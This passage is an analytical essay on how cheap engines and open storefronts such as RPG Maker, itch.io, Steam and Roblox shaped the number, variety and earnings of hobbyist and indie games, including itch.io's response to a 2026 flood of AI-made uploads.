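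Japan's hobby scene has survived the arrival of easier ways to sell. At a recent Tokyo event, a parent and child were showing their first game demo with help from other exhibitors, as Rock Paper Shotgun's *Japanese PC doujin are keeping indie games creative at Tokyo Game Dungeon* describes. ("Doujin" is the Japanese word for self-published hobbyist work.)

### Default art and the stigma

RPG Maker reached English speakers in 2000 through an unauthorised translation by a Russian student who called himself Don Miguel. Many of its first Western users were teenagers who could not draw, so they copied art from commercial games such as Chrono Trigger. This copying was illegal and meant they could not sell their games.

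The official English versions of RPG Maker changed what users were allowed to do and what they aimed for. Degica, which became the Western publisher in 2011, banned copied art and put the series on Steam. It also released more art in the style of the stock set to help people who could not draw, and encouraged users to add their own. This was generous, but it gave thousands of people the same trees, houses and heroes.

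At about the same time, Valve opened Greenlight, which let Steam users vote on which games to admit. RPG Maker users flooded it with submissions, and players came to see the stock art as a sign that little effort had gone into a game. In 2016, a community manager for Degica complained about people submitting a "10 minute effort game".

Relatively few RPG Maker games got through. Steam added 30 in 2014, 99 in 2015 and 135 in 2016, when they made up 2.6% of the year's new games, according to PC Gamer's *The surprising explosion of RPG Maker on Steam* (2017). Voters also saw the submissions that failed, so they came across more of these games than the release figures suggest. Still, the games earned a reputation for flooding Steam, probably because their shared art made them so easy to recognise.

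Few people who buy RPG Maker seem to go on to sell games made with it. The tracking site Steam Spy estimated that people had bought nearly a million copies on Steam by April 2018, while the three years of releases add up to 264 games. Some people bought several editions, and more games came out in 2017, but even three times as many games would be fewer than one for every thousand copies. Most people who buy an easy tool seem to play with it, give their games away or finish nothing. If an engine company forecasts tens of millions of new creators, probably only a small share of them would sell games.

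The stigma is a mild case of Akerlof's lemons problem. Buyers can spot stock art in a screenshot, and it tends to go with low effort, so good games that use it suffer. Ross Tunney, who made commercial RPG Maker games, thought custom art and music could still make an RPG Maker game stand out, but paying for them brings back part of the cost that the tool removed.

Players could act on the prejudice through Steam's tags, labels that let them search for a kind of game or hide it. Valve removed the "RPGMaker" tag in May 2026, and PC Gamer's *Steam killed its 'RPGMaker' user tag yesterday* reports that many of the affected developers were glad. They thought the tag had mostly helped people avoid their games, and players had also been applying it to games that only looked as if they were made with RPG Maker. Niche Gamer's *RPG Maker devs hurt the most by Steam tag changes* objects that fans of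 the tool will now struggle to find its good horror games among ordinary ones.

### Do constrained tools narrow what people make?

Games made with the same tool usually take a similar form. An RPG Maker game is usually a flat, tiled world with text boxes, and a Twine game is usually something to read. A few ingenious users have made shooting games and puzzles in RPG Maker, but they had to work around the tool's design.

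Ito describes several games with unusual subjects. In Seraphic Blue, the heroine must save the world but doubts it is worth the trouble. In Another Moon Whistle, a kindergarten boy has to settle quarrels where both sides are partly right. A self-described 15-year-old housewife made a game about running a village instead of exploring dungeons. Ito argues that these makers could not impress anyone with graphics and did not need to sell their games, so they put their effort into story and design. He chose striking examples, though, and also found many clones of Dragon Quest and Final Fantasy. Nobody seems to have counted how common each kind was.

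I think the comparison with Greenlight suggests that motive shaped the games as much as the tool did. Using much the same software, people who gave their games away made odd, personal ones, while people who were trying to sell made a run of lookalikes. The Greenlight sellers were also younger and less skilled than the makers of the famous free games, so motive cannot be the whole explanation.

AI tools may make games more alike in a less visible way, since they have no tile set for players to recognise. Madanamootoo and Alla report signs that the projects in their platform's logs resemble one another, and call creative diversity the decisive open question.

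### itch.io, a store with almost no gate

The programmer Leaf Corcoran launched itch.io in 2013. A developer opens an account, fills in a page, uploads the files and publishes, all without a fee. The developer sets the price, which can be zero, and can let buyers pay more than the minimum. The developer also chooses the store's share, which is 10% by default. The firmest limits have come from payment companies, whose pressure led itch.io to hide adult games from its browse and search pages in July 2025.

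Itch.io passed one million products in November 2024, including comics, books, soundtracks and game assets (art, sound and other parts for use in games) as well as games. A large share of the products come from game jams, events in which people make games on a theme against a deadline, often a single weekend. By mid-2026, jams on the site had drawn more than 557,000 entries.

Prices matter little for most of this work. Nathalie Lawhead, an artist who has published many games on itch.io, shared the figures for several of them. One free-to-download game from 2015 had brought in $39.50 from 1,429 downloads, or less than three cents each. Lawhead had not promoted it on itch.io, and it had done much better on another site, where popular YouTube players picked it up.

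### How a player finds a game on itch.io

A page published on itch.io works at once for anyone with the link, but it appears in search, browse pages and recommendations only if the site indexes it. Automatic checks for malware and spam hold back suspicious pages for a person to review, and for years they also held back many legitimate ones. In *October updates on indexing*, Corcoran, writing as leafo (2026), apologised for the delays and said that itch.io had loosened the checks and released about 215,000 blocked pages in a week. That took the index to well over two million pages.

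A new game appears at the top of the "Most Recent" list only once, when it is first indexed. The *Content creator quality guidelines* advise developers to finish the page before then, and forbid them to delete and recreate it to return to the top. After that, the game's visibility depends on tags, which place it on pages such as the one for free horror games, and on rankings that favour already popular games. A jam gives it one more chance to be noticed, since entrants commonly play and rate one another's work.

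Players also reach itch.io through links from elsewhere, such as a developer's post on Twitter. Corcoran told PCGamesInsider.biz that the site tracks these visits separately from those that come from its own pages. It gets plenty of visits from outside links, but Corcoran had come to care more about regular visitors who browse and buy. Those regular visitors are nearly the whole audience for a developer with no following.

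In autumn 2026 itch.io users were creating about 6,000 pages a day, or four a minute. If they published every page immediately, each would drop out of the fifty newest after about twelve minutes. Itch.io declines to publish figures for individual projects, so nobody outside the company knows how large an audience a typical game gets. Two smaller pieces by Lawhead, an established artist, had 261 and 147 downloads, so the median game probably has fewer.

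### Why many makers don't mind

A developer in the Unity forum thread *itch.io Thoughts* had used pay-what-you-want pricing for a simple game for an eye-tracking device, and reported without complaint having "never seen a dime". The developer had hoped for feedback, and for someone like this, 20 thoughtful players may be enough. People who enter game jams have often had their reward by the end of the weekend, before anyone downloads the game.

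Other makers use itch.io to test their games cheaply. How To Market Game's *more games that made the itch io to steam transition* (2025) describes how the developers of the shooting game NIMRODS posted an early version there for feedback and kept improving it in public before selling it on Steam. Jeremy Johnston's free jam game The Roottrees are Dead collected $3,000 in tips in a month, according to How To Market Game's *benchmark itch io traffic* (2025). Another developer liked it enough to pay for a full version, which sold on Steam for $19.99 and earned over a million dollars. Peglin, another jam game, earned more than a million dollars in a week after its makers expanded it for Steam.

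These cases come from a marketing blog and were chosen because they succeeded. There must be many thousands of unsuccessful jam games for every Peglin. But testing an idea in a jam takes only a weekend, and a developer who learns that nobody likes it avoids the year of unpaid work included in the earlier two-person budget.

This changes what free entry predicts, because making a game is a large part of the reward for hobbyists, so falling revenue drives few of them away. The effort of finishing a game held their numbers down, and AI is now reducing that effort.

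### What itch.io asks about AI

Itch.io aimed its first AI labels at assets. AI-made pictures had been filling the store's asset section, and Lawhead complained in November 2024 that they were spoiling a valuable resource for beginners who needed good art. Five days later Corcoran, writing as leafo (2024), announced in *Generative AI Disclosure tagging* a new question on every project's editing page about whether the project contains material from generative AI and, if so, whether that material is graphics, sound, text or code.

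Itch.io required asset sellers to say whether they had used generative AI, but let game makers leave the question blank. It said this was because the rights to AI material are uncertain, which matters more to a buyer who plans to put the material in another product. Makers who answer "no" get a "No AI" tag, so players who search by that tag miss every game whose maker never answered. Itch.io can remove anyone who lies from its index.

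The code category is broad. Corcoran told one developer that asking ChatGPT a question to learn something does not count, but pasting its code into the game does. By that standard, a large share of new games would now need the label, including many whose art and writing are made entirely by people.

A separate rule treats mass-producing pages with automated systems as spam, along with games that AI made with "minimal human intervention". Itch.io may remove such pages from search, but it allows people to publish AI-assisted games that are clearly labelled and add something for players.

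Both rules came under strain in autumn 2026. *Itch.io deletes terabytes of AI spam and enforces TTRPG disclosures* (Girdwood, 2026) reports that new pages rose from about 3,000 to 6,000 a day in two months, largely because some users were uploading dozens of AI-made projects. At that rate itch.io would gain about as many pages in a year as it had indexed since 2013. Slashdot's *Itch Is Being Flooded By AI-Generated Garbage* (2026) reproduces a reply in which itch.io said that downloads and purchases had not doubled, so the extra pages either got far less attention each or took it from older ones. Slashdot also quotes a writer for the games site Aftermath who looked at the latest releases and found many that were plainly AI-made but had no AI tag.

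The surge was already under way in October, when itch.io loosened its checks, but that decision may have made it more visible. Corcoran had called the change "kind of an experiment". Looser checks let more new pages reach the lists that visitors see, though they do not by themselves create new pages.

On 3 November itch.io said it had deleted terabytes of bulk AI uploads. It also made disclosure of AI use compulsory for tabletop games, books, comics and soundtracks, and added an AI filter to its search results. Disclosure is still optional for video games, although Steam requires it. For video games, the filter therefore relies on developers to volunteer the information, and those who upload in bulk have the least reason to do so.

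Kerr (2026) reports in *itch.io expands generative AI filtering as some users call for widespread ban* that some users want a complete ban. Itch.io has instead treated the flood of "slop" games as spam, according to Chan (2026) in *Itch.io frames inundation of "slop" games as spam problem*. A commenter on the 2024 announcement had made the best case against a ban, arguing that nobody can reliably identify AI text, so people would use the rule to harass developers they disliked, who would have no way to prove their innocence. Volume is easier to check, because an account that publishes forty games in a week stands out whatever tools its owner used.

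Itch.io's rules for game jams forbid people to enter unrelated jams for publicity but do not mention AI, and each host decides what to accept. Some ban generative AI, some ask entrants to declare it, and some run jams for people who want to try it. A jam with 50 entries is small enough for the host to play them all and ask the makers how they worked.

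## Unity, Unreal and Godot, and the opening of Steam

In the early 2000s, small teams that wanted to earn a living from games faced two obstacles that hobbyists could mostly ignore. A professional engine could cost six figures, and when Steam began selling other companies' games in 2005, Valve selected each one. By 2017 good engines were free and anyone with $100 could sell on Steam.

### What an engine does for a small team

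To make a hero jump onto a platform without an engine, a programmer writes a loop that runs perhaps 60 times a second. On each pass the code reads the buttons, changes the hero's speed slightly to imitate gravity, moves the hero, checks for overlap with a platform, corrects the position and redraws the screen. The programmer then writes code for sound, menus and saved games, and repeats much of the work for every kind of machine the game runs on.

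In Unity, the developer places the hero in a scene and attaches two ready-made components. The Rigidbody makes the hero fall and bounce, and the Collider gives the hero a solid outline. A few lines of code set how high the hero jumps when the player presses a button. Unity does the rest and can export the game to PCs, phones and consoles.

Chang and Kim (2020) write in *Software Development Kits and Product Innovation* that an engine also typically handles animation, networking and memory. They classified the people credited on games by job and found that 28.9% did technical work, including testing. Another 32% worked on art, design and music, and most of the rest worked in direction, administration or marketing. An engine does part of the technical work, and writing their own engine could easily have taken the two people in the earlier budget another year.

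### From $125,000 to nothing

Studios have licensed engines since the 1990s. id Software built its 1993 shooter Doom with the core software largely separate from the art, levels and rules, so other companies could license the software and build their own games on it. Around 2000, id cut the price of its Quake II engine to a flat $125,000, according to GameSpot's *Quake III Licensing Info*. Before that, it had also taken nearly 10% of a game's wholesale revenue.

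Unity came out in 2005, at first only for the Mac. In October 2009 the company stopped charging for its basic edition, which had cost $199, but kept charging $1,499 for the Pro edition (Unity, 2009). The engine had more than 10,000 developers at the time and 1.3 million by 2012.

In March 2014, Epic Games began offering the whole Unreal engine, including its source code, for $19 a month plus 5% of a game's gross revenue (Sweeney, 2014, *Welcome to Unreal Engine 4*). A year later, it dropped the subscription and exempted the first $3,000 each game earned per quarter from the royalty (Sweeney, 2015, *If You Love Something, Set It Free*). Epic now takes its 5% only from a game's revenue above $1 million.

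Godot, originally a studio's in-house engine, went further. In January 2014 its co-creator Juan Linietsky announced that anyone could use it. He wrote in *First public release!* (Linietsky, 2014) that a lifetime was not long enough to add every feature he wanted, and that he hoped other developers would contribute. The source code followed in February under the MIT licence, which lets people change the engine and sell games made with it without paying anyone.

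The table applies these terms to the two-person game from the first section, assuming it sells 25,700 copies at $10, just enough to break even. Royalties apply to the full $257,000 that players spend, before the store takes its cut.

| Terms | Cost to the two-person game |
| --- | --- |
| Quake II engine, around 2000 | $125,000, before release |
| Unity Pro, 2009 (two licences) | $2,998, before release |
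| Unreal, 2014 (two subscriptions for a year) | $456 before release, $12,850 after |
| Unreal, 2015 (sales spread evenly over a year) | $12,250, after release |
| Unreal today | $0 |
| Godot | $0 |

The timing of the payment mattered as much as its size. A team had to find $125,000 before it knew whether anyone would buy its game, whereas a royalty costs nothing if the game fails. By charging a royalty, Epic in effect shared its customers' risk, which it could afford to do because it collected royalties from the successful games.

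An engine company can also raise its prices later. In September 2023 Unity announced a fee for each installation of a game above certain thresholds. Developers protested, and Unity cancelled the fee a year later. One developer in the Unity forum thread *Game Engines Report 2025 (Video Game Insights, Steam only)* noticed that web searches for Godot had jumped when Unity announced the fee.

Engine companies also opened asset stores, where developers sell one another trees, animations, sounds and chunks of code. Unity's store opened in 2010 and had about 40 million downloads by 2018. Epic opened its store in 2014 and kept 30% of each sale at first, then later 12%. Good games use these parts too. The small team behind Hollow Knight, one of the most admired indie games of the 2010s, used PlayMaker, a visual scripting tool from Unity's store, to control the game's enemies.

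### From hand-picking to a $100 fee

When Valve's staff chose which games to sell on Steam, a small developer could spend years on a game and have it rejected with little explanation. In August 2012 Valve opened Greenlight. Developers posted a trailer and screenshots, Steam users voted on whether they would buy the game, and Valve chose from the games with the most support. After receiving many joke entries in the first days, Valve added a one-time $100 fee, which it gave to charity. It approved ten games in the first batch, and by 2014 it was often approving dozens at a time.

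Votes were a poor filter, because some developers offered free copies in return for them and voters had only a trailer to judge by. But hand-picking had been worse at letting in unlikely hits. In early 2017 Valve said that more than 100 Greenlight games had each earned at least $1 million, and that it would probably have rejected many of them under the old system. That fits Aguiar and Waldfogel's finding that much of the benefit of open entry in music came from songs that looked unpromising beforehand.

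Steam Direct replaced Greenlight in June 2017. A developer fills in tax and identity forms and pays $100 per game, which Valve returns once the game has brought in $1,000. Valve had considered a fee of up to $5,000. Its staff still test each game, but according to Valve's *Review Process*, they check whether it runs and matches its store page, not whether it is good.

### What the release count can and can't tell us

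The figures below are approximate and come from sites that track the store, except the 2020 figure of 9,654, which comes from Madanamootoo and Alla. The sites differ in what they count as a game and whether they include games Valve later removed. PC Gamer's RPG Maker figures, for example, imply about 5,200 releases in 2016, a thousand more than the table shows.

| Year | New games on Steam | Change in tools or store |
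| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 300 | Unity's asset store opens; its basic edition is already free |
| 2011 | 300 | |
| 2012 | 400 | Greenlight opens |
| 2013 | 500 | |
| 2014 | 1,600 | Unreal moves to $19 a month; Godot becomes free |
| 2015 | 2,600 | Unreal drops its subscription; Steam begins offering refunds |
| 2016 | 4,200 | |
| 2017 | 6,000 | Steam Direct replaces Greenlight |
| 2018 | 7,800 | |
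| 2019 | 7,700 | |
| 2020 | 9,700 | |
| 2021 | 11,300 | |
| 2022 | 12,400 | |
| 2023 | 14,300 | |

The number of games released on Steam each year grew twelvefold between 2013 and 2017, but free engines may not explain the whole rise. The number of releases is the number of games people want to sell on Steam multiplied by the share Valve admits. Releases would have grown twelvefold if people had finished twelve times as many games and Valve had admitted the same share, or if the number of games had stayed the same and Valve had admitted twelve times the share. Nobody outside Valve has a good count of the games it turned away.

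Unity's free edition had been out for three years by 2012, but the number of games released on Steam had barely grown, so Valve's selection of games probably kept the number down. Releases tripled in 2014 as Valve sped up its approvals. Unreal's price cut that March came too late to explain much of the increase, since few teams could learn a new engine and finish a game by December. Some of the 2014 releases were also old games that publishers had brought to Steam.

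Steam's entry rules hardly changed after 2017, yet annual releases nearly doubled between 2018 and 2023. Other factors must have driven that growth, such as better tools, more people who knew how to use them, or more customers. Even in this period, the effects of accessible engines and Steam's opening are hard to separate, because people have more reason to learn Unity if they can sell what they make. The lack of growth in 2019 is hard to explain simply, since engines were already free and the store was already open.

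Steam's audience also grew, from a peak of around 3 million people logged in at once in 2010 to more than 30 million in early 2023. That is about a tenfold increase, but the number of new games each year grew nearly 50-fold, so there were roughly a fifth as many users per new game.

### How Steam decides what to show

In 2010 Steam added about six games a week, few enough for an interested customer to look at every one. By 2023 it was adding 39 a day. Valve responded by letting almost everything in and using software to choose which games to show each customer. It does not sell advertising space in the store, so a developer cannot pay for a place on the front page.

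The process starts before release, with wishlists. Steam notifies players when a game on their wishlist comes out and emails them when its price falls by 20% or more. Wishlists also help a game get onto Popular Upcoming, a list of games about to be released. How To Market A Game advises developers to collect at least 7,000 to 10,000 wishlists before launch to have a good chance of appearing there, though there is no fixed cut-off. Developers can expect another 750 to 2,000 wishlists a day while their game is on the list.

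Every game gets at least some attention on release day. Valve's *Visibility on Steam* explains that Steam puts each game into a pool of new releases. When a logged-in user opens the New Releases queue, Steam draws games from that pool, starting with those that have had the fewest views and skipping any whose tags or type the user has filtered out. This works much better for an unknown developer than a plain list of the newest games, because a game does not lose its place when 39 others arrive the next day.

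After that, a game's visibility depends mostly on whether people buy and play it. Games that sell well can reach the New & Trending list on Steam's front page. The earnings required are secret and vary by country and language, according to How To Market Game's *Killing the myths behind Steam's visibility* (2023). The front page also lists the ten top sellers, and each tag and genre has its own list, so a modestly successful city-building game can still be visible to people who like the genre. Steam also personalises the front page, based on the games each user owns and plays and the games their friends play.

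Steam's ranking software treats all games with at least 40% positive reviews the same, whether the score is 45% or 95%. Steam is less likely to feature games that score below 40%. Reviews also affect ranking indirectly, because shoppers read them and sales affect ranking.

Valve does not list refunds among its factors, but they cancel purchases, so a game that many people return presumably falls on the sales lists. Developers can later announce a major update and have Steam show it on the front page to people who own the game or have wishlisted it. Valve also runs seasonal sales, themed festivals and Next Fest, where players try free demos of upcoming games. A festival is one of the few chances for a team with no following to collect wishlists from strangers.

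Developers argue about the details of how Steam promotes games because they cannot see the code. How To Market A Game reported in 2023, after a meeting with Valve, that wishlists gained over a short period decide which games appear in the Discovery Queue, a personal set of suggestions. Valve now says that wishlists mostly do not affect ranking, though Popular Upcoming is an exception. Valve may have changed the system, or one account may be wrong. The same blog had told developers that bringing in visitors from outside Steam would lead the software to promote a game. Its post *What I heard from Valve at GDC* (2025) acknowledges that a Valve speaker later told a conference audience this "just isn't true".

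Outside visitors do help if they buy. If two equally good $10 games launch with 8,000 and 300 wishlists, and a tenth of those people buy in the first week, the first game takes $8,000 and the second $300. The ranking software then shows the first game to more people, because its sales are much stronger evidence of demand, and the gap grows. Most bad games drop out of view at this stage, so having many more of them does players little harm. It hurts developers who release good games without a following, because the software can't distinguish an unwanted game from one that hardly anybody has seen.

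### Asset flips and Valve's removals

Asset stores and Steam's open submissions made a new kind of business possible. Someone could buy a ready-made zombie shooter for a few dozen dollars, change the title and sell it on Steam. At a price of $1, with Steam keeping 30%, 143 sales covered Steam's $100 fee.

Some of these sellers made money without real players. Steam gives people virtual trading cards for playing certain games, and the developer gets a share when they sell the cards. They gave thousands of free copies to automated accounts, which ran the games and sold the cards. In May 2017, Valve began withholding cards until a game showed signs of real players. This removed the reward without anyone having to judge which games were bad.

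Valve has removed games in bulk because of how their sellers behaved. In 2016 it removed the games of Digital Homicide, a prolific maker of cheap games, after the studio sued 100 Steam users over their comments. In September 2017 it removed more than 170 games from one group, Silicon Echo Studios, which had released dozens of them that summer. In November 2019 it removed nearly 1,000 games from a handful of publishers that it accused of abusing its developer tools.

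Valve has rarely removed games from Steam for poor quality alone. In June 2018 it announced that it would allow everything on Steam except games that were illegal or "straight up trolling". A lazy game made from bought parts is neither, and a rule against bought parts would also have excluded Hollow Knight, which used them.

### Who sold more

According to Game Industry Library's *The Big Game Engine Report 2025* (2025), custom engines, which studios build for themselves, powered only 13% of new games by 2024, down from over 70% in 2012, while Unity powered 51%. The engines' shares are different when measured by copies sold.

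| Engine | Share of copies sold, 2014 | Share of copies sold, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Custom engines | 74% | 42% |
| Unity | 12% | 26% |
| Unreal | 13% | 31% |

These shares come from VG Insights' *The Big Game Engines Report of 2025* (2025). Compared with the 2024 release shares, they suggest that the average game with a custom engine sold about six times as many copies as the average Unity game. Custom engines tend to belong to large studios with famous series and big advertising budgets, so the engine probably explains little of this difference. Unity games do very well in some genres, and made up 52% of city-builder sales in 2024, according to App2Top.

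These figures cover only games that sold at least 1,000 copies, which leaves out most of the failures. They include about 13,000 games, while Steam added well over 70,000 in the same period. Unity's share of all games could be quite different.

Small developers as a group gained a lot. Independent games earned 48% of Steam's revenue from full-game sales in 2024, twice their share in 2018, according to figures Madanamootoo and Alla cite. This is the best single piece of evidence for Sweeney's optimism, but "independent" describes who owns and publishes a game rather than how small the team is, and one hit can shift the total. Palworld, from an independent Japanese studio, sold millions of copies on Steam in early 2024. Releases also more than doubled over those six years, so the average independent game did not necessarily earn a larger share.

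### Do shared engines make games more alike?

*Trade-offs to using standardized tools* (Miric, Ozalp and Yilmaz, 2023) examined the use of middleware in console games. Middleware here means engines and other large components that studios license from outside. The study found that games using it were less novel on average but sold more.

The details come from an earlier version, *Paradox of Middleware* (Miric and Ozalp, 2020), which covers games released for PlayStation and Xbox consoles between 2000 and 2009. To measure novelty, Miric and Ozalp turned each game's written description into a list of word counts. For each year, software drew a boundary around the descriptions of all earlier games, and a new game counted as more novel the further its description fell outside it. They then compared games from the same publisher, genre and year.

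Games scored 0.003 lower on novelty, on average, for each additional licensed component they used. The standard deviation among comparable games was 0.005, so using two more components was associated with a drop of more than one standard deviation. Each additional component was also associated with 29% higher revenue, though this was small compared with how much revenue varied between games.

Studios choose their own tools, so those already planning conventional games may have been more likely to buy engines. Miric and Ozalp tried to account for this using a change in American visa rules. A 2004 quota made it harder for studios to hire foreign programmers and for programmers already on visas to change employers. Studios that already employed many of them had cheap labour that could not easily leave, and so had less reason to license software. Using only the differences in middleware use that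 the visa rules predicted, the researchers again found that middleware was linked to lower novelty and higher revenue. The novelty result was weak, significant only at the 10% level.

*Development tools enabling innovation but at what cost*, from the Strategic Management Society, explains that ready-made modules save money and contain fewer errors, but are hard to customise beyond what their makers planned for. That seems plausible, though a description is a crude guide to how a game plays, since a strange game can have a conventional blurb. Middleware was associated with larger projects, and the researchers think studios spent the savings on improving their games, so this was not a study of cheap games flooding a store.

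Newer engines may restrict developers less. Chang and Kim found that commercial engines generally helped studios combine either technical features or themes in new ways, but made studios less likely to do both at once. Unity and Unreal were exceptions in the 2010s. Their explanation is that engines with many customers earn more money to spend on new features, which gives developers more to combine.

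### The indiepocalypse

As releases multiplied, some developers expected a collapse. Jeff Vogel, who had been selling role-playing games from his own small company since the 1990s, published an essay in May 2014 called "The Indie Bubble Is Popping". He argued that too many developers were dividing a limited amount of money, which is the same reasoning as the free-entry model. By 2015 people were calling the predicted collapse the "indiepocalypse". Others, including Ryan Clark, who designed the rhythm game Crypt of the NecroDancer, thought the fear was overblown. When Sweeney made Unreal free in March 2015, he noted that indie developers were "all facing a crowded market".

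Vogel was largely right about the typical game. Estimates circulating among developers and publishers around 2018 put a new release's usual first-year sales in the low thousands of copies at best. Sales like that might cover the two-person game's cash costs but would fall far short of paying its makers a wage.

But the business as a whole did not collapse. Releases went on rising, independent games took a growing share of Steam's revenue, and players kept finding new favourites. Stardew Valley, which Eric Barone made alone over more than four years, passed Greenlight and was released in February 2016, when the pessimism was at its height. It has sold tens of millions of copies across all platforms. Among Us, a Unity game from a three-person studio, reached Steam in November 2018 but attracted few players until streamers began playing it in the summer of 2020. Its success shows that a game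 can recover from a poor launch, but also that Steam's software can fail to bring such a game to its audience for nearly two years.

Vogel's argument assumed a fixed amount of money to be divided, but the audience was growing, so these years were easier on developers than he assumed. His own company also survived and has kept releasing role-playing games, several of them partly funded through Kickstarter by fans of the earlier ones.

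## Minecraft and Roblox: making games inside a game

A developer who finishes a game in Unity still has to find players, take payments and, for online multiplayer, rent servers. People who make games inside Minecraft or Roblox start with the platform's existing audience. The platform's owner also handles payments, provides servers or does both, and in return sets the rules and may take a share of the money.

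| | Online game made in Unity, sold on Steam | Minecraft server | Roblox experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can play | Anyone who buys it | Anyone who owns Minecraft | Anyone with a free account |
| Who pays for servers | The developer | The server's owner | Roblox |
| Who takes payments | Valve | The server's owner | Roblox |
| Maker's share of spending | About 70%, less any engine fees | All of it, less hosting and payment fees | About 27% |

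### Minecraft

Minecraft's landscape is made of blocks, each a metre across, which players can dig up and stack into anything from a hut to a cathedral. Markus Persson released the first public version in 2009, and the game has since sold more than 300 million copies. Most of what players build is scenery, with no rules or goal of its own.

Redstone, a Minecraft material that carries signals, lets players build working machines. To make a hidden door, a player puts a pressure plate on the floor and lays a trail of redstone dust from it to a piston in the wall. Stepping on the plate sends a signal along the trail, and the piston moves part of the wall. A redstone torch goes dark when it receives a signal, so it turns "on" into "off". When two trails join, the combined trail carries a signal from either one. Players can make any logic circuit from torches and joined trails, and they have built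 calculators and simple computers this way.

Command blocks, which came out in 2012, run typed instructions, such as moving a player or adding to a score. Map makers used them to write game rules and published puzzle and adventure maps for other people to download. Mods can add almost anything because they change Minecraft's own code, but their makers usually have to program in Java, which is much harder than using RPG Maker.

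Several kinds of game started or took shape in Minecraft. In Skyblock, a 2011 map, the player starts on a tiny floating island with a tree and a few supplies and has to produce everything else. In Bed Wars, each team defends a bed that lets its players return after dying. By 2012, Minecraft servers were also running last-survivor contests modelled on The Hunger Games, years before Fortnite made battle royale famous, though the commercial battle royale games descend more directly from mods for the military game Arma. Two Minecraft mods, IndustrialCraft and BuildCraft, inspired Factorio, a game about building automated factories that has sold millions of copies.

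Earning money from this work has been harder. Mods have to be free, although their makers can accept donations. Since 2014, Minecraft's rules have let server owners charge for entry and sell decorative items, but not advantages over other players. A big server can still be a substantial business. Hypixel, which hosts Bed Wars and a version of Skyblock, peaked at more than 200,000 simultaneous players in 2021.

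The Minecraft Marketplace opened in 2017. Approved partners use it to sell maps, costumes and other additions for a virtual currency. By April 2021, those creators had generated more than $350 million, according to Microsoft, which owns Minecraft. The approval requirement keeps out most hobbyists, who still share their work through independent websites.

Most people who build in Minecraft are just playing. The minority who use it to make games with new rules soon need command blocks or Java. But modders could test odd ideas on people who already owned the game and knew its controls. That made Minecraft a good place to invent new kinds of game, though few of the inventors earned much there.

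### From Roblox Studio to the home page

Roblox opened in 2006 and has almost no games of its own. Its users play games made by other users, which the company calls experiences. An average of 138 million accounts logged in each day during the third quarter of 2026.

Suppose a teenager wants to make an obstacle course, a common type of Roblox game known as an "obby". They open Roblox Studio, the free editor, and place blocks in the air for players to jump between. To make one block deadly, they attach a script of about five lines that sets a character's health to zero on contact. Roblox provides ready-made checkpoints. The course works for many players at once without extra code, because Roblox runs the servers and keeps everyone's screens in sync.

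The maker then fills in a questionnaire about the content, adds an icon and publishes. Players can join at once from PCs, phones and consoles, with no fee and no wait for approval. Roblox charges for hosting only once a game makes money. Younger children are harder to reach because, since June 2026, they have had restricted accounts, which in July gave access to about 30,000 of the platform's millions of games.

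Most of the competition is for a place on the home page, where the main list, Recommended For You, differs for each user. Roblox (2026) told shareholders in July that it had begun changing this list in April to favour games that keep people coming back. The ranking takes into account how many people press Play when they see a game's icon, how many of those leave almost immediately, on how many days players spend money and how much they spend. Roblox now tracks players for 28 days instead of seven.

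If Roblox shows the obstacle course to 10,000 people and 300 press Play, its play-through rate is 3%. If 120 of them quit within the first minute or so, its bounce rate is 40% and 180 players remain. A rival with a more exciting icon might attract 600 players and lose 480, leaving 120. Although the rival attracted twice as many players, the obstacle course kept more and has a better chance of being recommended over four weeks.

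The change cost Roblox money. Players moved from the viral hits of 2025 to games that earned less per hour of play, and bookings (what users spend on the platform) grew by only 8% in the second quarter, at the low end of Roblox's forecast. Roblox expects to make up for this eventually because players will stay longer. Roblox can adjust a formula and, within a few months, change which kinds of game make money for their makers.

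Makers can also buy sponsored places on Roblox, but not on Steam. More than 70% of the 100 games with the highest spending used them, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026). Roblox's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* reports that the average price of bringing in one play fell by over 40% during 2025, while the number of games using such advertising rose by more than 75%. Advertising is still a small part of Roblox's income, but it lets the company profit from crowding, because more makers have a reason to buy a place on the home page when more games compete for it.

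According to the same letter, the average user tried more than 24 experiences a month in 2025. That is a lot for people used to paying for each game, but a tiny fraction of the experiences available.

### From Robux to dollars

Players pay in Robux, a currency they buy from Roblox for roughly one cent each, depending on the pack size and where they buy it. Makers keep 70% of sales inside their games, so if the obstacle course sells a speed boost for 100 Robux, or about a dollar, its maker receives 70 Robux. Roblox buys Robux back at $38 per 10,000, so those 70 are worth 26.6 cents.

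Makers can cash out once they are at least 13 and have earned 30,000 Robux. Earning that much takes 429 sales of a speed boost, and it pays $114. Makers with fewer Robux can only spend them on Roblox, for example on advertising.

In June 2026 Roblox raised the exchange rate for some spending to encourage what it calls novel games. SQ Magazine calculates that the maker's share is 37.8% at the new rate. That is still about half of what a developer keeps on Steam. For the two-person game from the first section to break even, players would have to spend about $257,000 on Steam, or about $677,000 on Roblox at the standard rate.

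The comparison is somewhat unfair to Roblox, because its cut covers servers, moderation, app-store fees and versions for every device, and a Steam developer pays for some of these separately. The maker of the obstacle course also loses only time if nobody plays it. Roblox funds its services to unsuccessful makers from its cut of the successful ones' sales, much as Epic does with its royalty on Unreal games.

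### A thousand creators and everyone else

Roblox paid creators more than $1.5 billion in 2025, up from $923 million in 2024, according to Tubefilter's *Roblox paid creators $1.5 billion in 2025* (2026). Some of that rise may come from creators cashing out more of their earnings rather than from more successful games. Net Influencer's *Roblox Creator Activity Generated $752M in U.S. GDP in 2025* reports that, in a survey of American creators, the average share of earnings left on the platform fell from 58% to 28%.

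The most complete official figures on how Roblox earnings are divided among developers are for 2024. Roblox (2025) reports that the top 10 developers earned an average of $33.9 million, the top 100 an average of $6 million and the top 1,000 an average of $820,000. Each larger group includes the smaller ones. More than 17,000 creators cashed out that year, according to CUNY's *Roblox wants to grow up* (2025). Together, these figures give a rough picture of each group separately.

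| Rank in 2024 | Average earnings | Share of all payouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | $33.9 million | 37% |
| 11 to 100 | $2.9 million | 28% |
| 101 to 1,000 | $244,000 | 24% |
| The other 16,000 or so | $6,400 | 11% |

For the year to mid-2025, the three official averages rose to $38.5 million, $7 million and $980,000, according to Game World Observer. For the whole of 2025, the top 1,000 creators averaged $1.3 million. Sherwood News' *The top 1,000 Roblox creators earned an average of $1.3 million* puts their share at about 87% of the total, down from 89% in 2024. The total grew by more than 60% over the same period.

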